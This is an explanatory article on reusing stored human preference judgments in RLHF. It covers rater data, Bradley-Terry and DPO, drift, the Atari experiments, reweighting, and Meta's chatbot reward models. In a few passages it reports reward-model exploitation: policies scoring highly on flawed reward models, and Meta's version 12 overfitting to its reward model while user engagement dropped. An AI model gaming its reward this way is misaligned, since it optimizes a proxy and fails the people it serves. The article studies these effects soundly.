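# Reusing Stored Human Judgments in AI Training: Staleness, Inconsistency and Changing Preferences

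## What a stored human judgment records and how reuse can fail

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to compare the chatbots' answers, and they train later versions on the comparisons. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains one model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the first model scores highly. Papers call the people who compare the answers raters, annotators or labelers. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of collecting their judgments at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so developers have good reason to reuse them. A stored judgment is a rating, comparison or stated preference that a developer keeps and uses after the occasion on which the rater gave it. The developer may use it to train or test next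 year's model, or it may end up in another company's training data. Each of these uses assumes that the judgment still holds for a model or question the rater never saw, or at a later date.

### From the rater's screen to the record

Developers rarely publish both their human preference data and the way they collected it. An exception is HelpSteer3-Preference, an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA. The paper of the same name (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection in detail. A rater reads a conversation and two responses to its last message, written by two different models. The rater then picks a score from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero, and explains it in one or two sentences. If neither response is valid, the rater marks that instead. Three to five people rate each pair independently.

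Suppose four raters compare two drafts of an email declining a wedding invitation, and they answer −2, −2, −1 and +2. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most and discard the fourth, then average the three and round, which gives −2. If the three closest scores had been more than two points apart, they would have discarded the whole pair. Agreement between raters in the finished dataset is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering, and the figure covers only the judgments that were kept.

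NVIDIA's released record contains a domain, a language, the conversation, the two responses, the overall score, and up to three individual scores with their reasons. Training software needs fewer of these fields. The formatting function in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) reads the two responses and the overall preference. PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset* documents a loader, for a different dataset, that expects two columns, "chosen" and "rejected". In that format, our −2 becomes response 1 under "chosen" and response 2 under "rejected".

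A binary label also loses information about how strongly the rater preferred one response. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that a reward model (a model that predicts how people would score an output) matched raters' safety judgments 94.3% of the time when they had called one response significantly better, but 55.3% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. A file that lists only chosen and rejected responses doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of pair. Meta kept the strength ratings and used them to train the reward model to score responses further apart when raters had seen a clear difference.

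Other things drop out more quietly:

- No date appears among the fields that NVIDIA lists. The responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, which a user can learn from the paper but not from a row of the file.
- The instructions live in an appendix. They told raters of code to check for sufficient comments, so a preference for heavily commented code may partly be a preference of the guidelines' writers.
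- Nor do the listed fields identify the rater, though more than 6,400 people in 77 countries took part. Raters from one vendor mostly gave scores near −2 and +2, while raters from another clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained people differently, or that the second group had easier prompts. A "slightly better" may not mean the same thing from both.
- The reasons survive in NVIDIA's release, but a chosen/rejected format has no place for them.
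- The rejected response survives in a preference pair, but not when a developer trains only on the winners. A thumbs-up on a single answer never had an alternative to begin with.

Because of the last omission, "chosen" means only that an answer was better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong, as Lambert points out. Someone who later treats the chosen answer as an example of a good answer is assuming an endorsement that no rater gave.

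The missing date can matter even within one project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) compares labels that different people gave to the same tweet. Agreement (kappa) was 0.98 when all the labels arrived within a minute and 33 points lower when they arrived more than a day apart. This pattern could be found only because the labels had timestamps. Elapsed time may not be the cause, since the widely spaced labels came mostly from later batches, when academic pressure had spread the raters' work over more days.

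### From the record to a trained model

Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It assigns each response a score *s* and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If draft A scores 2 and draft B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises that to about 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, so comparisons identify only differences in score, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also explain that the basic version of the model assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, so it doesn't matter who gave the label.

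RLHF uses the formula in two steps. First, the developer builds a reward model by taking a language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjusting it until the chosen response in each stored pair tends to outscore the rejected one. Then the policy, the model in training, writes new responses to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because a policy that strays too far can learn to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. Raters never see most of these new responses, so the stored judgments affect them only through the reward model's estimates.

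Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that under the same penalty the best policy already implies a score for each response: up to a term that cancels within a pair, the score is a constant β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes the response than the starting model did. Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for one stored pair,

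$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, π the policy's probability for the response and π_ref the starting model's. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. An outdated judgment that contradicts the rest of the data is a pair of exactly that sort, so it keeps a large weight. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of gathering new ones, and DPO made that easy.

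Neither method takes as input when or why a rater made a choice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) identifies their shared weakness as the assumption that preferences stay stable. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell give a more general account in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the rater's objective or the date. They proved that standard preference learning averages over this hidden context and ranks each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to read about a grant for low-income students. Most users are well off and say no, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out for everyone.

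### Four ways for reuse to fail

An office manager might keep a sheet recording which of two lunches each colleague preferred. Reusing the sheet can fail in four ways, and a fix for one can do nothing for another.

The caterer may replace the sandwiches with noodle dishes. Everyone's tastes are the same, but the sheet compares only sandwiches. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the inputs change while the rule for labeling them stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. In preference training, each round causes a shift by changing the policy's outputs. Developers respond by collecting on-policy data, which are judgments of the current policy's outputs. Off-policy data are judgments of outputs from other or earlier models.

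There is good evidence that covariate shift matters, though its importance varies with the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that collecting judgments throughout training was important for summarization but not for simpler changes of style. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) trained a preference model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama and Mistral models, then tested it on pairs of responses from the paper's own model. It matched the human choice 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of these pairs may have been harder to judge, since two answers from one model are probably more alike than answers from two different models. Covariate shift is a reason to collect new judgments, but only a weak reason to delete old ones. Old judgments still hold for the outputs they compared, and Meta, which gathered new comparisons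 for each round of Llama 2, saw no harm from continuing to train on older public datasets as well.

A second failure occurs when stored judgments are reused for a different purpose, even if the outputs being judged are the same. Suppose the manager uses her lunch sheet to plan a client dinner with the same dishes and the same people. The sheet records what they wanted at their desks on a Tuesday, so she has to ask them about the dinner, and having them taste new dishes will not help. Similarly, a judgment of which response is more helpful does not establish which is safer. Meta gave its raters separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a separate reward model for each. The safety model correctly predicted 56.2% of helpfulness judgments, compared with 63.2% for the helpfulness model. The different questions put to raters do not fully account for this gap, because the two sets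 of judgments also involved different prompts. The remedy is to record the purpose with each judgment and have people judge the old outputs again when the purpose changes.

A colleague may also choose soup over salad on Monday and salad over soup on Wednesday without being able to say why. In that case, the manager should ask him more often. If he picks soup 80% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will be soup about 90% of the time. Clearer instructions may also help, as may dropping comparisons between options he can barely tell apart.

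Finally, a colleague becomes a vegetarian, or the office bans nuts. Somebody would now judge the same dish differently for a lasting reason, which is called concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies the term to any change in the data, including covariate shift, while *CaDrift* (2026) separates "real" drift from "virtual" drift, in which only the inputs change. The narrow sense is more useful here because real drift is what makes an old label wrong. Averaging helped with the soup-eater's wavering answers, but it does harm here because three old votes for the beef outvote one new vote against it. The manager needs to date the answers on her sheet, ask again, and then retire or discount the old ones.

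People can also change their minds about a response because they have used it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate 182 chatbot conversations straight away and rate 71 of them again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation for a trip they had discussed. Most revised trust ratings went down, which participants attributed to checking the answers against other sources and revisiting their options, not to the passing of time. The study was very small and lasted only two weeks, but it is hard to call the first ratings noise when the raters had learned something before changing them. Preferences can also go out of date when facts change. Liu and colleagues illustrate their survey with a pair in which the preferred response names Cyril Ramaphosa as president of South Africa, a preference that can last only as long as he holds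 the office.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, "staleness" means a lag between the copy of a model that generates outputs and the copy that learns from them, not the age of a human judgment.

### Telling a wavering rater from a divided group

Self-agreement is how often one rater gives the same answer to the same item on a later occasion, and between-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same answer to it. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) follows the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff in calling the first stability and the second reproducibility. Researchers usually measure stability by test-retest, showing the rater some of the same items again after a delay. The second session has its own problems, such as tired raters relaxing their standards. Amidei proposes looking instead for circular preferences within one session, where a rater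 prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

High self-agreement does not imply that anyone else would agree. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) tests its author's own grammatical labels for medieval Latin documents. He worked alone, and when he met the same phrases again weeks or months later, he gave the same part of speech 99.3% of the time. The paper warns that this shows a stable annotator, not what a second one would do, and that repeated phrases are the easiest place to be stable. Chatbot raters can also interpret a question differently from the developer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may be perfectly consistent while answering a question the developer did not ask. Stability can also differ between parts of one task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert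 reader divided three Sumerian myths in much the same places months later but gave the pieces different labels.

A little arithmetic shows what a self-agreement figure implies. Suppose a rater has a usual answer to a two-way choice and gives it with probability *p*, independently each time. The two answers match if both are the usual one, which has probability *p* × *p*, or if both are the unusual one, which has probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). So

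$$P(\text{repeat}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For *p* = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. A rater who departs from their usual answer one time in five will contradict themselves on almost one repeated item in three. Agreement is 82% for *p* = 0.9 and 52% for *p* = 0.6, barely above the 50% expected from random answers.

The formula assumes two possible answers, the same *p* for every item, independent answers and a usual answer that stays the same. Real items differ in difficulty. If *p* is 1 on half of them and 0.6 on the rest, the average is still 0.8 but the repeat rate rises to 76%. People who remember their first answer may also repeat it, in which case the answers aren't independent. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) hid five repeated photographs among many similar ones to prevent this, but still concluded that re-rating loses validity beyond five trials.

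A change in a rater's usual answer can push the expected rate at which her old and new answers match below 50%, which wavering alone cannot do. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that two independent answerers who are right with probabilities *m* and *p* agree with probability *mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*). The same formula applies to one rater before and after a change of mind, with *m* and *p* as her probabilities of choosing A. If she chose A 80% of the time last year and chooses it 20% of the time now, her old and new answers are expected to match 32% of the time.

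The general form also covers two different raters, and it exposes a weakness in relying on agreement between them. Suppose 80% of the stored judgments of a pair favor A. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same difference in score, about 1.39, whichever of these histories lies behind the figure:

| What produced the 80% | Two judgments by different raters, drawn at random | One rater, asked again later |
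|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers and picks A four times in five | agree 68% of the time | agrees 68% of the time |
| Four raters in five always pick A, the fifth always picks B | agree 68% of the time | agrees 100% of the time |
| Everyone picked A until a rule changed, then B; 80% of judgments predate the change | agree 68% of the time | agrees 0% of the time across the change |

A developer who measures only between-rater agreement gets 68% in every row. Repeating items distinguishes the rows, and the time between repeats matters. The true-and-error model in *individual true and error model getting the most out of limited data*, which comes from research on decision-making, treats each answer as the person's true preference at that moment plus a chance of error. Participants face the same or similar choices twice within each block of questions. Contradictions within a block measure error,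 and any additional contradictions between blocks months apart suggest that the person's preferences have changed.

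## Atari games in 2017: feedback given before training and during it

The clearest early evidence on when to collect human judgments comes from video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software to play seven Atari games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, without letting it see the score. It learned instead from people who watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. Games suit this kind of experiment because, unlike a chatbot's answers, they have an official score, which the researchers could use afterwards to check how well the software played.

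### Learning a game from two-second clips

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind ran the two steps of RLHF, training the reward model and training the policy, at the same time. While the policy played the game and learned from the reward model's predictions, the system cut pairs of 1.7-second clips from its play and sent them to a contractor. The contractor chose one clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell". The researchers trained the reward model on these answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the sum of the model's predicted rewards for each moment of a clip as the clip's score. As the policy improved, it produced new kinds of clips, and the contractors' answers about them updated the reward model.

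The contractors first played each game themselves for five minutes. Their guide for Pong listed knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle as good and letting it get past the player's own paddle as bad. They had to judge only what they saw in the clip and ignore how the player had got into that situation. At a few seconds per comparison, 5,500 comparisons took about five hours.

In most games, human feedback did as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic labels, generated by a program that picked the clip with more points. With synthetic labels, the policy matched or nearly matched reinforcement learning on the real score in Pong and BeamRider, but it never caught up in Space Invaders or Breakout. Human labels failed in Qbert, where the policy never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, human labels beat training on the real score because contractors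 rewarded any progress toward passing another car. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

Contractors compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy and then kept comparing newer clips throughout training, at a rate that had halved after 5 million steps and fallen to a tenth after 45 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight when the policy's behavior had shifted. Older labels were discarded even though nothing was wrong with them. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, kept every label, so the method can work without discarding any.

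### Collecting every label at the start

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. In one test they collected all the labels at the beginning of training and none later. The policy had almost as many labels (5,000 against 5,500) but performed poorly. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played rallies that repeated the same sequence of events endlessly.

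They explain that the situations a policy reaches keep changing as it learns, so labels from the start capture only part of the true reward. In Pong this probably happened as follows:

1. An untrained policy moves its paddle at random and misses most balls. Its clips show lost points and uneventful play, and hardly ever a point won.
2. From comparisons of these clips, the reward model learns that losing a point is worse than not losing one.
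3. The policy gets better at returning the ball. It now reaches long rallies, and positions from which it could score, that few or none of the labeled clips contain.
4. The reward model has to guess what these positions are worth. If it predicts no more reward for winning a point than for continuing the rally, training gives the policy no push toward winning.
5. A contractor who saw a rally beside a winning shot would pick the winning shot, but nobody is comparing clips any more.

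A little algebra shows why more of the same labels would not help. Suppose the score of a clip is *a* times the points won minus *b* times the points lost. For two clips with *w* points won and *l* points lost, the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference

$$s_1 - s_2 = a(w_1 - w_2) - b(l_1 - l_2)$$

If no stored clip contains a point won, *w* is zero for both clips in every comparison, so *a* has no effect. Values of 1, 0 and −1 for *a* all fit the labels equally well, and a million more comparisons of the same kind would not help choose between them.

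All the labels in this test were synthetic. The program that compared the clips applied one rule throughout and made no mistakes, so inconsistent ratings and changing preferences can't explain the failure. That makes the test an unusually pure case of covariate shift, but because no human gave the labels, it is not evidence about how human judgments age.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback throughout training. That is broader than their result supports, because their early clips were both old and monotonous. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, separated the two. They started with a fixed store of recordings in which a simulated robot moved between random points in a maze, and had people compare pieces of them. The robot learned to circle the maze counterclockwise, although no recording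 showed a full circuit. The pieces of a circuit were in the store, and that was enough. (Success on old data can mislead, though. On many standard benchmarks, Shin and colleagues could replace every reward with zero or a constant and the robot did about as well or better.)

Ibarz and colleagues widened the range of clips differently, by first training the policy to imitate human players. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, policies trained on preferences without human demonstrations made no progress. The team also found that policies persistently exploited errors in the reward model only when the preference feedback had been frozen. New feedback may eventually stop helping, however. In simulations of repeated rounds of labeling and training, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that improvements leveled off after about three rounds.

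### Praise that depends on how good the learner is

In the Pong test the old labels were incomplete but correct. Old praise can also be wrong for a better learner, as MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly: a bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to +50, and these were their ratings of the first step in the third round:

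| Dog's behavior in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the same step when it improved on bad behavior and punished it otherwise. Individual ratings varied widely, and the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that people are harshest on a mediocre dog.

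MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here *Q* is the total reward expected after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V* is the total expected from the learner's usual behavior there. Suppose crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest route 10. The detour then earns +5 for a dog that always crosses the green (*V* = 0), but −5 for a dog that always takes the shortest route (*V* = 10). The trainer's preferences haven't changed, but a developer who stored her +5 and used it on the better dog would be rewarding a detour she would now punish.

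Praise also fades as a learner improves. Once the dog reliably takes the best route, *V* equals *Q* and the advantage is zero. An older method called TAMER treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed reward. This can fail, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed with a small wheeled robot. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for staying still when it could see both the ball and a cylinder. The single reward was so much less than the earlier burst that it lowered the estimated value of staying below that of moving, and the robot drove off. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage and didn't have this problem. It learned five behaviors in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of its inventors.

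This affects comparisons less than ratings. If a rater compares two actions in the same situation, *V* is the same for both and cancels, leaving *Q*(*s*, *a*₁) − *Q*(*s*, *a*₂). A stored preference between two answers to one prompt should therefore stay accurate longer than a thumbs-up, which may have meant only that the answer was good by that chatbot's standards.

But *Q* can also depend on the learner, because it includes whatever the learner does next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the cliff road. If the car actually drives badly, training on that preference could make it drive off the cliff. In their human study, changing what people believed about an agent's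 abilities also changed their preferences. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) makes the policy that produced the behavior part of the learning problem, because a method that assumes all behavior came from an optimal policy will interpret the preferences incorrectly. The learner's abilities matter more for software that acts over many steps than for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops.

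### Reweighting old judgments

When stored judgments are correct but cover the wrong mix of outputs, a developer can try changing how much each one counts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why keeping the original weighting causes problems. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the outputs in its data. Similarly, the straight line that best fits the left half of a curve may miss the right half badly, and adding more points on the left won't fix it.

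More judgments of the old policy's outputs bring the reward model closer to the best compromise for the old policy, but training needs the best compromise for the current policy. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge on the right answer however much data it gets. If the reward model could represent preferences perfectly and the old data covered everything, the problem would disappear because one solution would suit both policies.

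Importance weighting multiplies each stored pair's contribution to the loss by how much likelier the current policy is to produce that pair than the old policy was:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{chosen}) \times \pi_{\text{new}}(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{chosen}) \times \pi_{\text{old}}(\text{rejected})}$$

The full ratio also includes the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response, in both the numerator and the denominator. These two terms cancel only if people would judge the pair now as they did then. Importance weighting can therefore correct for covariate shift but not for concept drift.

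Suppose a developer has 1,000 labeled responses, of which 100 are tables, and the current model writes tables 60% of the time. Each labeled table gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each other response gets 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. The weighted data now has the right mix, since the tables count for 600 and everything else for 400. The cost appears in the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses to measure how many samples really contribute to a weighted estimate:

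$$\text{ESS} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{100 \times 6^2 + 900 \times 0.444^2} \approx 265$$

The developer has 1,000 judgments, but the weighted estimates are about as noisy as estimates from 265 equally weighted ones. It gets worse quickly as the stored tables become rarer:

| Tables among the 1,000 labeled responses | Weight of each table | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
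| 600 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 6 | 265 |
| 10 | 60 | 28 |
| 1 | 600 | 2.8 |
| 0 | undefined | no estimate for tables |

For preference pairs, the weights of the two responses multiply. If the old policy drew both responses independently from the original mix, a pair in which both are tables gets a weight of 36, and 1,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 70.

Weighting makes 100 judgments of tables count as 600, but people still looked at only 100 tables. If raters approved of half of them, the standard error on that approval rate is 5 percentage points, compared with about 2 for 600 fresh judgments. Each mistaken label also counts six times. The calculation also assumes that the old tables resemble the ones the current model writes. If the new ones contain a kind of error that no old table had, reweighting the old judgments can't show what people think of it. The bottom row is an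 example of the Pong problem, where there was no winning shot to give more weight to.

The effective sample size can fall just as fast with real data. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) used old samples to estimate how a model would perform if it wrote *N* answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On a set of school mathematics problems, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts for *N* = 1 to about 25 for *N* = 256 and about 10 for *N* = 512.

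Formally, a language model never reaches the bottom row, because it gives every response a probability above zero. Ackermann and colleagues rely on this to justify their weights. In practice, though, a response with a probability of one in a trillion will not be in the dataset. Their guarantee reflects this difficulty, because its bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. Errors of this kind typically shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a maximum weight of 6 takes roughly 36 times as many comparisons.

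Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues show clear gains, though a larger reward model, not people, labeled the 278,496 pairs and judged the results. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a small model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard RLHF to 73.6% when the researchers twice paused training to reweight the old pairs and retrain its reward model. With GPT-4.1 nano as the rater, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three points.

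It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. To keep the estimates stable, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratios at 10 and then raised them to the power 0.001. This formula can raise a pair's weight by at most about 0.2%, and a pair that the current policy is 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely to write still keeps about 79% of its weight. They also changed the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point so that it kept the policy near its most recent version instead. In single runs, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, which is about two-thirds of the improvement from the full method, which reached 71.7%.

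The method also requires the old policy's probability for every stored response. A developer who has kept the old model can compute these probabilities, but they generally aren't available to someone who downloads a public dataset such as HelpSteer3-Preference, which doesn't list them.

MetaRM doesn't need such probabilities. Dou, Liu and colleagues described it in *MetaRM* (2024), later published as *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025). They noticed that as a policy changes, the reward model gives the policy's responses increasingly similar scores. MetaRM takes several unlabeled responses from the current policy to the same prompt and temporarily adjusts the reward model to spread their scores apart. It then computes the usual loss on old preference pairs with the adjusted model and uses the result to update the original one. In effect,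 old pairs that help to separate the new responses have more influence on the update.

On helpfulness, people preferred MetaRM's responses to the starting model's for 44% of prompts after one round, 65% after two, 69% after three and 65% after four. With only 100 prompts per comparison, the four-point drop could easily be chance. But the win rate also fell in the last round on the other two tasks, harmlessness and summarization, and GPT-4's judgments showed the same pattern. Spreading a reward model's scores apart adds no information about which response people would prefer. Dou and colleagues still needed people or GPT-4 to find out when to stop, and Meta likewise needed new judgments when it tested a reward model for its social chatbots on later batches.

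## Meta's social chatbots: a reward model tested on later batches of judgments

People can design AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built 15 versions of the model behind these characters between January 2024 and April 2025. It also reports how well a reward model trained on the judgments available on one date predicted raters' later judgments.

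Meta repeated the same cycle for each version of its chatbot. It released the chatbot, sampled conversations from users and in-house testers, and had trained raters pick the more engaging of two responses. It then added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones, retrained the reward model and used it to train the next version. In what Meta calls static annotation, raters read a finished conversation and judged responses to its last message. In interactive annotation, raters chatted with the chatbot character and judged its responses at every turn.

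### Accuracy on the next batch

The table shows how often four successive reward models picked the same response as the rater in static conversations. Guessing would give 50%. Bold marks batches that were not in a model's training data.

| Trained on judgments up to | Batch of September 23, 2024 | October 18 | November 18 | December 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2024 | 72.5% | **57.2%** | **55.8%** | **57.5%** |
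| October 18 | 71.5% | 72.1% | **55.7%** | **55.5%** |
| November 18 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | **61.9%** |
| December 29 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model beat guessing by 22.5 points on its own batch but by only 7.2 points on October's, so it lost two-thirds of its advantage in 25 days. On interactive chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to between 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three, about the same as guessing.

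Retraining with the new batch fixed this each time without lowering accuracy on the old batches. The December model matched raters on the September batch slightly more often than the September model had. A developer who looked only at a single average could easily miss the problem, because the September model still scored 65.2% on all the static data through December combined.

These results suggest that Meta's old judgments were still usable but didn't cover the new conversations. If raters in December had reversed the preferences of raters in September, one reward model would have had trouble fitting both sets of judgments. Nie and colleagues credit their nearly constant guidelines, which they changed only when the product required it. That may explain why the batches were consistent with each other, but not why each new one was so hard to predict.

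The evidence that preferences stayed the same is also weaker than it looks, because the old batches remained in the training data, where the model could be expected to keep doing well on them. A large reward model can also tell old conversations from new ones by their style or subject, and could learn a separate rule for each. Nie and colleagues don't report having current raters judge a sample of the September pairs again, which would test directly whether preferences had changed. They also didn't train a model on the December batch alone, so the table doesn't show whether the old judgments helped with the new conversations or merely did no harm.

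### Why accuracy fell

Time alone does not explain the loss of accuracy well. Accuracy fell by 15 points between the September and October batches, then stayed about the same for two more months. It dropped least over the longest gap between consecutive batches, the 41 days from November to December. If people's tastes had been changing gradually, accuracy should have fallen steadily as a model aged, and fallen more over longer gaps.

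Meta's releases fit the pattern better. It released version 10 on September 30, version 11 on October 25 and version 12 on November 25, so exactly one new version separates each batch from the next. Version 10 also began sending images without being asked. This looks like covariate shift, but other things changed between batches too:

- Meta revised the questions it put to raters in response to online feedback, new features and failures it had noticed. It also adjusted the guidelines after deciding that version 12 used too many emojis, probably in time to affect the December batch. That batch was nevertheless the easiest for the previous reward model to predict.
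- Some of the alternative responses came from a pool of models. If one model in the September pool usually wrote the winning response, the reward model could have learned to recognize its style, which would be useless once the pool changed.
- A batch's test pairs may share characters, raters or even conversations with its training pairs. Nie and colleagues don't explain how they set the test pairs aside.

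The last two possibilities would mean that the 72.5% was too high, because part of it came from what the model had learned about that batch and not from what it had learned about what people find engaging. Meta's experiment on rater agreement provides some support for this, since newly trained reward models matched single raters' labels on held-out pairs only about 60% of the time. The labels in that experiment may have been noisier, though.

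Under any of these explanations, the September reward model was a poor guide to October's conversations. But if familiarity inflated the scores, the December model's 74.2% would also be too high, and Meta would have less reason to trust the model on the next chatbot's responses. A fairer test would hold out whole conversations, some of the raters and some of the models that wrote the responses.

### Old conversations as training prompts

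Stored conversations can go out of date too, not just judgments. During reinforcement learning, Meta's chatbot writes the next reply in a recorded conversation, and an earlier version of the chatbot may have written the previous replies. Nie and colleagues trained two chatbots from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. They then randomly assigned users to one or the other in an A/B test.

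The chatbot trained on recent conversations did better. Engagement depth, which measures how much people used the product when they used it at all, was 10.6% higher. Engagement breadth, the average share of the test period in which people were active, was 1.6% higher. The difference in depth is about as large as the gain from some new versions of the chatbot.

One likely reason is that language models copy the style of the conversation so far. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so the reward model could not favor them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they attribute to emojis in the conversation history. A developer who trains on old transcripts may therefore bring back an old chatbot's style even with a good reward model. Users' interests may also have changed between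 the two sets of conversations, and the A/B test can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the chatbot's style. The test also doesn't show that the old judgments were wrong, since it varied the conversations and not the labels.

### The failure of version 12

Optimizing too hard against a reward model is a risk even when the model was trained on fresh judgments. Before releasing a new version of its chatbot, Meta measured how often the reward model scored the new version's responses above the previous version's. The next table compares these win rates, on conversations from users and from in-house testers, with the results of the A/B tests.

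| Version and release date | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, in-house conversations | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (October 25, 2024) | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 (November 25, 2024) | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 (January 5, 2025) | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 (February 14, 2025) | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 (March 25, 2025) | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

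Version 12 had the highest win rate on user conversations and the worst result with actual users. The 95% confidence interval for its change in depth runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the chatbot to give responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably, and that it had overfitted to the user conversations.

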